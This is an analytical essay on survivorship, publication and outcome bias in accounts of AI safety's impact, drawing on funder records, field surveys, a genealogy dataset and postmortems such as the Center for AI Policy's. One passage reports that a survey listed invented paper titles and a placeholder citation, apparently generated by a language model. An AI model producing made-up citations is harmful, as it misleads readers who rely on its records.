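# Survivorship and selection effects in accounts of AI safety's impact

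## How a record of successes can mislead

Most accounts of what AI safety research, policy work and advocacy have achieved come from projects that lasted, because these still have a website and staff with a reason to publicize the work. Projects that closed or produced no results leave fewer records, so an estimate of how often AI safety work succeeds will probably be too high if it is based on the available records.

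*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is a natural source for estimating how often technical AI safety organizations fail. The survey was posted in September 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people in the field. Its main table has 70 rows and a column for the year of closure, which is filled in for only three rows, all with 2024. (The survey's summary gives 68 active organizations, which doesn't quite match the table, and one group is listed twice.) At face value, the field lost no technical organizations for more than two decades and then lost three in one year.

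That is hard to believe, and the way the author built the table goes some way to explaining it. The author looked for organizations in 2025 with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an automated research tool, and then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked there. A three-person group that folded in 2019 and let its web address lapse would be very hard to find that way. For the survey's actual purpose, measuring the size of the field today, this is a reasonable method. The trouble starts when someone reads the table as a history. (A companion table of 45 governance and advocacy organizations has no closure column at all.)

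The survey's growth figure has a related weakness. The author fitted a curve to the number of active organizations in each year from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 24% a year. Every closed organization missing from the table would have raised the count for some earlier year, so these omissions make the early part of the curve too low and the growth look too fast. But one commenter thought the table also left out dozens of organizations that are still active, which would make growth look too slow. The table alone doesn't show which omission has the larger effect.

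### Some terms

An impact narrative is an account that credits a person, project, organization or field with having changed an outcome. For example, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its announcement said that from 2015 "we jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" by supporting people and organizations that went on to do field-defining work (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The claim may well be true, but the sentence mentions only grantees who succeeded, so readers can't tell from it how many others funded in the same years produced nothing of note.

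A record of successes leaves out the denominator, which is the full set of attempts, successful or not. Readers need the denominator to work out a base rate, the share of attempts of a given kind that reach a stated outcome. Without it they have only a sample, so it matters how cases got into that sample. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the way cases enter a sample is related to the thing someone wants to measure. The survivorship effect is a selection effect that arises when cases that ended or failed drop out of view.

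### A model of visibility

Suppose funders back 100 projects and 20 of them succeed. Some years later, an observer can find 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. The observer therefore sees 18 successes and 24 failures, and concludes that 43% of projects (18 of 42) succeed. This estimate is more than double the true rate of 20%, even though every project in the sample is real and correctly classified.

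In general, let $p$ be the true base rate, $s$ the share of successes that an observer can see and $f$ the share of failures. Visible successes make up $ps$ of all attempts and visible failures $(1-p)f$, so the apparent rate is

$$a = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

With $s$ fixed at 90% and $p$ at 20%, the visibility of failures moves the answer like this:

| Share of failures visible | Successes seen | Failures seen | Apparent success rate |
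|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 80 | 18% |
| 90% | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| 60% | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| 30% | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 0% | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The apparent success rate rises faster as fewer failures remain visible. It rises by seven points when the share of failures that are visible falls from 90% to 60%, and by 26 points when that share falls from 30% to 10%.

The formula is easier to think about in odds, meaning successes per failure:

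$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{s}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

So only the ratio $s/f$ matters. In the example it is 3, which makes the observer's estimate of the odds of success three times too high. An observer who saw 30% of successes and 10% of failures would make the same mistake from far fewer cases. More data of the same kind doesn't help either. With 10,000 projects instead of 100, the observer would still get 43%, and would be much more confident in it. The relative error is largest when success is rare. With a ratio of 3, a true rate of 2% looks like almost 6%, nearly triple, while a true rate of 80% only rises to 92%.

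Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{af}{af + (1-a)s}.$$

If the observer knew that $s$ was 0.9 and $f$ was 0.3, this would turn 43% back into 20%. But the visible cases carry no information about $s/f$. An apparent rate of 43% fits a true rate of 43% if successes and failures are equally visible, 27% if successes are twice as visible, and 7% if they are ten times as visible. The observer would need the missing cases, or at least a random sample of them, to choose between these rates.

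Selective reporting can also make the success rate look too low. A policy group that got a clause changed may have good reason to keep silent about it, while a public collapse makes the news. If observers saw 30% of successes and 90% of failures, they would estimate a true success rate of 20% at about 8%. For AI safety as a whole, overestimation seems more likely than underestimation, but that is a judgement about $s$ and $f$ and could be wrong for some kinds of work.

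The model also treats all failures as equally likely to be forgotten, which they aren't. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in April 2024 after nineteen years, still has a website crediting it with inspiring a "vibrant ecosystem" of organizations. Few closed projects have anything similar, so $f$ is an average over a few well-remembered cases and many that hardly anyone remembers.

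### What closed mutual funds did to the averages

Measuring the size of the effect requires a field where someone has recovered the missing cases, such as finance. A mutual fund pools investors' money and buys shares or bonds with it. When a fund does badly, the company running it may close it or merge it into another fund. McDonald (2004) reported in *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns* that the databases fund companies and the media generally used erased the track records of these funds. Averages from such a database therefore cover only the funds that survived.

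Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided survivorship bias by taking all the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and following every one forward. Funds that later failed stayed in the sample because they had entered it before anyone knew how they would do. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate its return. They found that leaving out the funds that disappeared overstated the industry's returns by about 0.9 percentage points a year.

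Other estimates are similar. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, reports 0.8 points from one earlier team and 1.4 from another, whose figure was for funds that had survived ten years. Dimensional's more recent *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* covers US stock funds from 1991 to 2020 and uses alpha, the return left over after allowing for the risk a fund took. The median surviving fund had an alpha of −0.84% a year. When the funds that didn't survive were included, the median was −1.44%. Looking only at survivors hid about two-fifths of the typical fund's shortfall.

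Swedroe's *How Survivorship Biases Happen* describes a study by the data firm Lipper of the 568 stock funds that existed in 1986. Their average return that year was 13.4%. In 1996, Lipper recomputed the 1986 average using only the funds that still existed and got 14.7%. The average rose because the 24% of funds that had disappeared were left out. If these are simple averages, the missing funds must have returned about 9.3% in 1986, more than five points less than the survivors.

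A later version of *Mutual Fund Survivorship* shows theoretically that survivorship bias in average performance typically grows with the length of the period studied, when survival depends on several years' results. By the same logic, a twenty-year history of AI safety would be more prone to this bias than a review of last year's grants.

The size of the bias in the fund figures doesn't carry over to AI safety, where closures arguably distort the record less. Funds tend to disappear because they perform badly, so a record that omits them makes funds look better than they are. The survival of charitable projects depends less on merit. Coefficient Giving argues that a company that never turns a profit eventually runs out of money, but that philanthropy has no comparable mechanism for moving donations toward whatever works. The Future of Humanity Institute, by its own account, closed after its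 university faculty froze its hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew staff contracts, which does not obviously reflect the quality of its research. If closures were close to random with respect to quality, they would remove successes and failures at similar rates, and $s/f$ would stay near 1.

That argument only covers closures, however. A researcher whose project fizzled doesn't have to close anything in order to stop mentioning it.

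### Wald's bombers

Popular explanations of survivorship often begin with Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the usual telling, the military wants to add armour where returning bombers have the most bullet holes. Wald tells them to armour the engines, which have few holes, because planes hit there did not come back.

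In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for "the best bits" of the story, only Wald's own highly technical memoranda and two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, neither of which mentions Wald. But a postscript reports that Wallis did write, in a separate note, that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald reasoned from the missing planes. So the reasoning has decent support, though the dramatic confrontation doesn't. The famous picture of a plane covered in red dots isn't evidence either. *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, by Liu, traces it to the designer Cameron Moll, who made up the dots around 2005.

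The memoranda contain something that the legend tends to leave out, which is that Wald had the denominator. In the first worked example in Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Assume that enemy fire brought down all the missing planes, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability $q$. Then the planes that return with two hits are a fraction $q^2$ of all the planes that took two hits, and dividing 20 by $q^2$ recovers the full number. Doing this for every row must give back the 80 planes that did not return unhit:

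$$\frac{32}{q} + \frac{20}{q^2} + \frac{4}{q^3} + \frac{2}{q^4} + \frac{2}{q^5} = 80.$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.85$, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. Like the correction formula above, this calculation divides what we can see by the chance of seeing it. It works only because Wald knew that 400 planes had set out and made an assumption about how they were lost.

A later example, with hypothetical data, is closer to the legend. The engine area makes up about 25% of the target for cannon fire but has only 14% of the cannon hits on returning planes. Wald uses that gap to derive a 53% chance that a cannon hit on the engine destroys the plane, and he adds that such results can serve as "guides for locating protective armor". Casselman's remark that Wald said nothing about what the military should do is therefore a little too strong.

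### Three other biases

People use "survivorship bias" loosely for several related errors, only some of which a complete list of attempts would correct. The survivorship effect itself occurs when someone uses the 2025 table of organizations to estimate how long AI safety organizations usually last, because the table leaves out organizations that ended.

In publication bias, results go missing even when the teams that produced them survive, because whether a result gets published depends on what it was. Suppose ten teams each test a way of detecting deception in language models. One gets an encouraging result and publishes it, and the other nine move on to something else without publishing. A register of experiments would reveal the nine unpublished tests, but even a perfect register of organizations would not, since all ten teams may still exist. The visibility formula applies here unchanged,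 with $s$ and $f$ now standing for the chances that a positive and a negative result are published.

Outcome bias can mislead a reviewer even when the record is complete. It means judging whether a decision was sensible by how it turned out, rather than by what the decider knew at the time. A funder might back two unproven researchers on equally good evidence, only for one to build a tool that every major AI company adopts and the other to burn out. A reviewer who praises the first grant and calls the second careless has made this mistake.

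Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was predictable all along. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it is hard to recall how speculative a grant for AI safety looked in 2015. The bias can make a funder's record look worse as easily as better, since a bet that now seems obvious gets less credit than it may deserve. A complete list of grants would not correct this, but written predictions from the time would help.

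### The funders

In AI safety, the closest equivalent to Wald's count of planes sent out is usually a funder's list of grants, because a funder records whom it paid before anyone knows how the work will go. Four funders matter most here.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly directs money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. By its own count, it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including AI safety.

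The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many to individuals, for work on global catastrophic risks, including AI. A reviewer later examined each of its 2018 and 2019 grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is the second-largest funder in the field. It asks several recommenders how much they would value giving more money to each applicant, and an algorithm called the S-process combines their answers.

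The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and others behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It ended that November, when the exchange went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received money they had been promised, so a project on the fund's list of grants may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the project itself.

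## What counts as a failure, and how lists of the field record it

A funder's list of grants shows which projects began, but calculating a success rate also requires judging how each one ended. Counting closed organizations as failures and open ones as successes misclassifies some of them, because a research group can close while its ideas spread, or stay open for years after dropping the work it started with.

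### Kinds of ending

Closure, when an organization or project stops operating, is the easiest ending to count because it usually has a date and sometimes a public announcement.

An organization pivots when it continues to operate but gives up its earlier aim or line of work. Changing its name or adding a programme alongside the old one doesn't count as a pivot.

An idea or method is absorbed when it stops being a separate safety topic because others have adopted it. It may then look abandoned to someone who only searches for safety papers about it.

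A dormant project hasn't closed but has produced nothing for a stated period, such as a year. With a one-year limit, a theory group that publishes every eighteen months would count as dormant a third of the time. Dormant projects can resume work, so this year's count may need correcting next year.

Finally, an organization can keep its staff and go on publishing or holding events without affecting the outcome it hopes to change. This is the hardest failure to record, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the organization. It may also be very common, given how little a charity's survival depends on merit.

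Organizations that stay open without having an effect cause a different problem from the missing failures in the visibility model, because observers see them and count them as successes. Suppose that out of 100 projects, 20 succeed and stay open, 30 close, and 50 stay open without having an effect. An observer who has a complete list and treats survival as success would put the success rate at 70%. The true rate is 20%, and finding more closed projects would not correct the error.

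An organization's closure also doesn't show what happened to its ideas or its people. Researchers can leave a group while it is still running, or continue its agenda elsewhere after it closes. So a useful record would track the organization, the ideas and the people separately.

### Four test cases

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that shut in 2024, is a clear case of closure. Sandberg (2024) called its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, "an epitaph" and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete.

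The people and much of the work outlasted the institute, though. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as a programme there, became independent before the closure and is still running. Allan Dafoe, who led that programme, now works at Google DeepMind. Owain Evans, another former researcher at the institute, leads TruthfulAI, a nonprofit that studies deception and hidden reasoning in language models. An entry reading only "closed, 2024" would leave all of this out. But crediting the institute with everything its former staff did later would overstate its impact, since some of them would presumably have done similar work anyway.

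Whether a list records a closure can depend on whether it counts projects or organizations. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. This closure, ten months into a four-year plan, would appear on a list of projects but not on a list of organizations, because OpenAI still exists.

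OpenAI's Superalignment team ended, but its leaders and at least some of its ideas carried on elsewhere. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has the note "No named successor to Superalignment" under OpenAI, and under Anthropic it lists Leike as head of a team called Scalable Alignment. Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. The review also still has a section on weak-to-strong generalization, one of the team's main lines of work, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. That section lists four outputs from the year to November 2025.

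The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest technical AI safety organization, has pivoted twice. In 2013 it moved from public outreach to mathematical research on agent foundations, which tries to describe formally what an ideal agent is and how it would reason. In 2024 it moved from technical research to policy and communications. MIRI has survived for more than twenty years, but the mathematical programme was its main work for about eleven of them.

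MIRI didn't solve the problem it had set itself before its 2024 pivot, so that attempt ended without success. But the pivot wasn't necessarily a failure of the organization, because leaving an approach that no longer looks promising can be a good decision. A record that counted pivots as failures would also favour groups that never reconsider. It is better to count attempts, so that MIRI's mathematics and its policy work are separate entries in the denominator, each with its own outcome. Agent foundations needs another entry because groups such as Orthogonal and Dovetail still work on it, and the 2025 review listed ten outputs under that heading.

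Learning from human feedback was not tied to a single organization that could close. In the method that Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others published in 2017, people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers then train the main system to score well on the predictions. Versions of this method became a standard part of training commercial chatbots. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on what it calls iterative alignment, a broader category of work on shaping a model's outputs, with funding from most of the industry.

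This is absorption, and whether it counts as success depends on the original aim. If the aim was a method that AI companies would adopt, the work succeeded about as fully as any safety research has. If the aim was to make much more capable systems safe, wide adoption is weak evidence of success or failure. Anyone computing a base rate has to choose which of these outcomes counts as success before looking at the cases, or they may be tempted to pick whichever one the best-known projects reached.

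### A genealogy of 323 events

A genealogy of the field, posted online in July 2026, is meant to record how its research directions began and ended. It covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 actors and 18 research directions. Each row gives the year, the actor, the direction, the type of event and a primary source, along with the author's confidence in it. The sources include company blogs, nonprofits' tax filings, funders' announcements and the Wayback Machine's copies of old web pages. These copies can turn up organizations that a search of the live web would miss.

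The author also counted preprints that matched search terms for various research directions, and used both kinds of data to describe three outcomes. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), evaluations and AI control are rising. Learning from human feedback and value learning (trying to infer what people want) were absorbed. Agent foundations and the broad study of global risks associated with the Future of Humanity Institute faded.

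The preprint counts are essential for telling absorption from death. In the event log, the last entry for reward modelling, the line of work that led to learning from human feedback, is from 2017. With only the log to go on, a reader might conclude that it died that year. But the number of matching preprints rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. (The search terms also cover newer ways of training on people's preferences, so this is the growth of a family of methods.)

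Calling a direction "rising" is less informative than it seems, because almost everything in the field was rising. The author's count of all safety preprints grew almost elevenfold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Interpretability, the main example of a rising direction, grew from 69 to 657, roughly keeping pace with the field. If a direction had published the same number of papers every year, its share of the field would have fallen by about nine-tenths, but it would still appear on the author's chart of directions that continue to publish.

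The author concludes that directions rarely disappear, but the data support this only for directions large enough to have a name, and only in the sense that they rarely disappear completely. A direction had to attract enough recorded work to get a name before it could be one of the 18. If two researchers tried an idea for a year and dropped it, it probably isn't among them.

The record of organizations is thinner, with 11 pivots and three closures: the FTX Future Fund in 2022, and the Future of Humanity Institute and the Superalignment team in 2024. The 14 events involve ten organizations, because MIRI pivoted three times and OpenAI and Open Philanthropy each appear twice. One of Open Philanthropy's pivots was in 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving and reorganized into thirteen funds. By the definition above, that would be a pivot only if it had also given up a line of work.

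Three closures among 129 actors, or about 2% in more than two decades, can't be right as an estimate of how often organizations close. The Superalignment team was part of a company that still exists, and the dataset omits well-known closures. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, closed in 2023, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, closed in 2025 after running short of money. Both were well known to people who followed the field, so the dataset has presumably missed a larger share of obscure closures.

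The author warns that the number of events reflects how much someone recorded rather than how much happened. The dataset has five events for 2005 to 2012 and 82 for the two and a half years from January 2024, excluding grants and other funding. Part of that increase is real growth, but the author also searched recent years in far more detail and relied on retrospectives for the early ones. All three recorded closures date from 2022 or later, but the early records are so sparse that they would probably include no closures even if some had happened.

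Some of the genealogy's entries also came from other lists. The author found new organizations through an analysis of field growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently the same 2025 survey whose closure column was almost empty. If so, some of the foundings in the genealogy are of organizations that could still be found in 2025. Many of the recent research milestones came from the Shallow Review. Agreement among these lists is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent searches would be.

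The funding data are similarly skewed towards large, visible cases. The genealogy lists 79 itemized grants worth $763.6 million, an average of almost $10 million each. Some of these entries are a fund's total for a whole year or the budget of a government programme. A small grant that paid one researcher for six months and led nowhere would not be visible in such a total.

### The map and its graveyard

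The AISafety.com map is a directory of organizations, courses, blogs and other projects. The first version appeared in 2023. Its makers filled it from a spreadsheet, and *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* asked readers to send corrections through comments, a form or a chat server. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced a later redesign, said there was "value in being able to view discontinued projects" and that the new map had a graveyard for them.

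That graveyard is hard to find now. According to the announcement, a searchable list below the map would show the same data. On 25 March 2026 this list had a little over 300 entries in the announcement's sixteen categories, and no graveyard. The page has a "Status" label next to "Category", so the site may keep discontinued projects behind a filter. But the list has no count of them, and no entry for the Future of Humanity Institute or the Center for AI Policy.

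A few inactive projects appear among the active ones. The entry for Paul Christiano's blog describes it as no longer active but worth reading for its archive. AI Safety Support is included as an organization that now mainly hosts a long list of resources. These entries make sense in a directory that helps newcomers find useful things, since an old blog can still be useful in a way that a closed advocacy group can't. For someone studying failure, though, this means closed projects are more likely to stay on the map if they left behind something people still want.

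Corrections from readers can make the imbalance worse. *Map of AI Safety v2* unintentionally left out Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, and added it after a commenter asked about the omission. An active organization has staff and friends who notice when it is missing, but hardly anyone checks whether a directory includes a group that folded in its first year. In the visibility model, reader corrections raise $s$ more than $f$, so the list gets more accurate about the present while the ratio between $s$ and $f$ gets worse.

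Old copies of the map could be more useful than the current one. A copy from 2023 would list projects running then, before anyone knew which would last. A researcher could look up every entry on it today, much as Elton and colleagues did with mutual funds. A project that had disappeared might have merged with another or changed its name rather than closed, so the researcher would have to check each one.

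### The Shallow Review

The Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical AI safety, has the most explicit policy on failures. Arb Research states that it also tracks things "which didn't pan out". The 2025 edition covers about 70 research agendas and 800 links, from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry.

The review's graveyard for 2025 has two entries. One is half of FAIR, Meta's long-standing AI research laboratory, including its work on an architecture called JEPA. The other is "Science of Evals", followed by "but see", which suggests that it isn't entirely dead. The FAIR entry is also partial, since the review lists a FAIR alignment team among Meta's active groups.

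Three more entries appear under a separate heading for organizations without public technical output that year: Conjecture's work on "cognitive software", Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs. Arb Research adds that they are otherwise active. Their public research was dormant by the definition above, so counting them as failures would be a mistake.

According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the team put agendas without public output at the bottom and moved inactive ones to the graveyard. In most of these cases, the team asked people from the agenda whether it had missed anything, so the labels are probably more reliable than those on a list made only by searching the web.

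Still, two graveyard entries among some 70 agendas, or about 3% in a year, would be a poor estimate of how often research agendas fail. The team collected a year's papers and posts, so it would seldom notice an idea that never produced one. Shallow Review acknowledges that it mostly captures legible work on legible problems. The team also splits, merges and renames agendas between editions. If an agenda from 2024 has no section in 2025, it may have ended without being listed in the graveyard, or it may have moved into a larger category.

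The review records some failures as outputs. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, and gave this research a lower priority. Arb Research includes the post among DeepMind's outputs for the year, which is reasonable, because a published negative result is an output. The review's section on sparse coding, the wider family of such methods, has 44 outputs. Neither a graveyard nor a count of papers would show that one team was moving away from an approach while many others were working on it.

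Readers also found errors in Shallow Review. Someone from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment, commented that the three outputs listed for its work had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder instead of a web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had made these up. Shallow Review describes using language models for one simple task at a time, with people watching the results closely, but they apparently missed these errors. The list of 57 outputs from attempts to break or mislead models also includes at least two works twice.

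Mistakes like these make active agendas look slightly more productive than they are. The review is still usable as a guide to current research, since the links worked and most entries presumably had real titles. But it took someone from AE Studio to notice that the review had listed the company's papers incorrectly. If a list credited an invented paper to an abandoned agenda, the error could stay there for years.

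### How long do organizations last?

A researcher who used an accurate list to estimate how long AI safety organizations survive would still face two timing problems. The first is late entry. An organization may be several years old when a list first includes it, and a project that shuts down before anyone lists it will never appear. The second is censoring, which occurs when an organization is still running at the end of the count, so its full lifespan is unknown.

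Here are ten hypothetical organizations, with ages in years. To keep things simple, closures happen only at the end of a year.

| Organization | Age when first listed | Age when last observed | State at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Closed |
| B | 0 | 2 | Closed |
| C | 0 | 4 | Running |
| D | 0 | 3 | Running |
| E | 1 | 3 | Closed |
| F | 2 | 5 | Running |
| G | 2 | 4 | Closed |
| H | 2 | 6 | Running |
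| I | 3 | 6 | Running |
| J | 3 | 5 | Running |

Four of the ten organizations have closed, but a 60% survival rate is misleading without a time period, since D might close next year. The four lasted 2.5 years on average, which understates how long the ten last because the other six are still running and are all already older than that.

The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, looks at each year of an organization's life separately. For each year, it counts only the organizations that were on the list when the year began and that the researcher observed until the year ended. J, for example, doesn't count in its first three years. If J had closed at age two, it wouldn't be on the list, so its survival to age three is no evidence that young organizations are safe. D counts for three years and then drops out of the calculation, but not as a closure.

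If $n_i$ organizations are under observation in year $i$ and $d_i$ of them close, the estimated share that survives the first $t$ years is

$$S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

For the ten organizations, this gives:

| Year of life | Under observation | Closed | Survived that year | Survived since founding | Survived since founding, ignoring late entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
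| 1 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 56% | 80% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 83% | 47% | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 83% | 39% | 58% |

About 39% of organizations survive four years. The figure in the last column is 58%, calculated as if the list had included all ten from the start. Both columns adjust for censoring the same way, so the whole difference comes from late entry.

The same figures show roughly how many organizations the list missed, using a step similar to Wald's calculation for the bombers. F, G and H joined the list at age two. If only 56% of organizations reach that age, these three represent about 5.3 founded. Repeating this for every row gives a total of about 15 founded, so around five probably closed before the list could include them.

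This correction assumes that, among organizations of the same age, the listed ones are no less likely to close than the unlisted ones. That is doubtful if a group gets listed because it has just won a large grant, and in that case even 39% would be too high. The correction also assumes that organizations recorded as running really are running. A website can stay up long after the last employee has left, and a researcher who relied on it would miss the closure.

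The method also needs some organizations that the list has included since their founding. In the example, the first-year estimate depends on only four, and if A had still been running when the count stopped, the four-year figure would rise from 39% to 52%. Most real lists provide even less data. A researcher who began with the 2023 map would first observe an organization founded in 2005 when it was eighteen years old. It could help show how long organizations of that age last, but it would add nothing about the early years, when many projects may fail.

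The answer changes again if the question is about the work rather than the organization. Suppose C had pivoted at the end of its second year. C would still count as a surviving organization, so the figure for organizations would remain 39%. But its original line of work would have ended, and the share of original lines of work that last four years would be 24%. If others had absorbed C's method instead, the researcher would need to record that as a separate outcome. Counting it as a closure would treat adoption as failure, and counting it as censored would assume that the method still faced the same chance of ending as the other lines of work.

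## Why few failed projects leave a written account

Even a complete list of closed AI safety projects wouldn't explain why each one ended. Finding out usually requires a written account by someone who was there, and few failed projects seem to have one. To write one, someone from the project must have the time, be willing to put their name to it, be free to tell the story and expect people to read it.

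### From an ending to a published account

Staff have little time to write about a failed project because the money has often just run out. They are looking for other work, and nobody is paying them to write an account. In 2023 the head of AI Safety Support announced its closure in a few short paragraphs, explaining that "if I wait till I write a longer explanation, it will not happen". Projects that fade slowly are even less likely to produce an account, because there is no particular day when anyone would write it.

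Some people are reluctant to have their names attached to a failure. In one discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked whether ambitious projects fail less often than people expect, since most of the founders they knew of were doing well. Their examples included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange later went bankrupt. One person replied that they had quit a job in 2017, spent about a year studying machine learning and got no offers from the safety organizations they applied to. They had felt an urge not to post this, "in case it makes it more likely that I fail again", and suspected that survivorship bias was strong. Another person had tried to make recommendation algorithms safer, burned out as the project's only developer and went through unemployment and homelessness. They were only then starting to feel like writing about it.

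A third reply came from a founder of a charity that raised $25 million from poker players. The founder had come to see the charity as a mediocre use of talent but failed to admit this while running it, and a successor closed it. So this step excludes accounts from people who still hope for a job or a grant in the same small field, and from founders who haven't yet decided that their projects failed. The people who replied were presumably more comfortable talking about failure than those who didn't.

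Some people who want to describe a failed project can't tell the whole story, because clients and politicians expect confidentiality and former colleagues may dispute what happened. The founder of Coordinal Research, a startup that tried to automate safety research and wound down in 2026, wrote a long account but chose not to go into the splits with two successive co-founders. People may also be wary of criticizing funders. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. A commenter on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous forum post, pointed out that someone who criticizes a former funder may need that funder's money for the next project. Reviewers hold things back too, and the one who examined the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants kept a fuller version of the review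 private. Failures caused by personal conflict, misconduct or a funder's mistake are therefore likely to be reported without that cause, or not reported at all.

Finally, people are unlikely to write an account they expect no one to read. The closing announcement of the Center for Effective Aid Policy, a charity outside AI safety, received 538 karma, the forum's measure of votes. A researcher whose six-month grant led to an inconclusive result can't expect nearly as much attention. People who want to change something have more reason to write, so published accounts probably over-represent failures that support an argument.

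A failed project's chances of getting past each step multiply. Suppose 100 projects fail, of which 10 are organizations with staff and 90 are grants to individuals. The figures in this table are invented, and each percentage applies to the projects that got past the previous step.

| Step | Organizations | Individual grants |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has time to write | 90% | 50% |
| They are willing to be named | 80% | 50% |
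| They are free to speak | 70% | 80% |
| They expect readers | 80% | 20% |
| Share of failures with an account | 40% | 4% |

That gives about four accounts from organizations and four from individuals. Someone who read all eight would think that half of the failures were organizations, when only a tenth were. No single step removed more than 30% of the organizations, but together the steps left 60% of them without an account.

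### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for laws to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, its initial money came through Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It launched in June 2023 with four volunteers and had ten staff by January 2025. That May, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that it would otherwise have to close within 30 days. Soon afterwards, Kraus announced in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that CAIP was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding".

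In September 2025 a former member of CAIP's policy team published a postmortem, writing of CAIP's impact that "we don't really know". CAIP's activities can be counted: 406 meetings with congressional staff, eight briefings, a model bill and public endorsements of about a dozen other bills. Their effects are much less clear. CAIP's strongest claim is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills. None of the three bills passed, and outsiders can't check the claim because the offices are unnamed. Green-Lowe wrote that naming them would seriously breach Washington norms.

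The postmortem's author also credited CAIP and other groups with improving press coverage of AI safety advocates. Someone who read a draft suggested that journalists had moved on to covering the AI industry once its influence in Washington became obvious. The author found this fairly convincing and included it in a footnote. Most impact narratives give rival explanations less attention than this.

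The author wrote that CAIP had probably hired too quickly, which left some people in roles that didn't suit them and the team short of technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. The author at first believed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but gave more weight to CAIP's own failings after talking to people who knew the funders.

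The author still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high. Funders worried that a weak group would use up policymakers' limited attention or make AI safety a partisan issue. The author replied that a good meeting can make a politician more interested in hearing from other groups, and that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. They also estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, with a 90% range of 1% to 15%.

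A low share doesn't show that the bar is too high, because the share also depends on how many advocacy groups applied and how good they were. The author's main evidence on the other side is that other advocacy groups had started up without any public trouble raising money, which suggests that CAIP's problems were its own. This evidence has a similar gap, because a group that every funder turned away at the start wouldn't be around for comparison.

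CAIP's director published several funders' refusals. The Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures gave no reasons. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". It found CAIP's lobbying record better than expected, but still not strong enough. It also confirmed part of the postmortem's argument by saying that it applied an "especially high bar" to groups with CAIP's tax status, partly because gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment and donors are scarce. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP more than once.

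In forum comments, Green-Lowe argued instead that co-founder Thomas Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons" and that funders gave this far too much weight. Neither Open Philanthropy's email nor Longview's mentions Larsen. Elsewhere, Green-Lowe wrote that Larsen's reasons included frustration that CAIP wasn't powerful enough to accomplish its mission in time, which a funder could reasonably take into account. Green-Lowe also wrote that he would probably have accepted a specific criticism, such as the name of someone CAIP had offended, but that no funder offered one.

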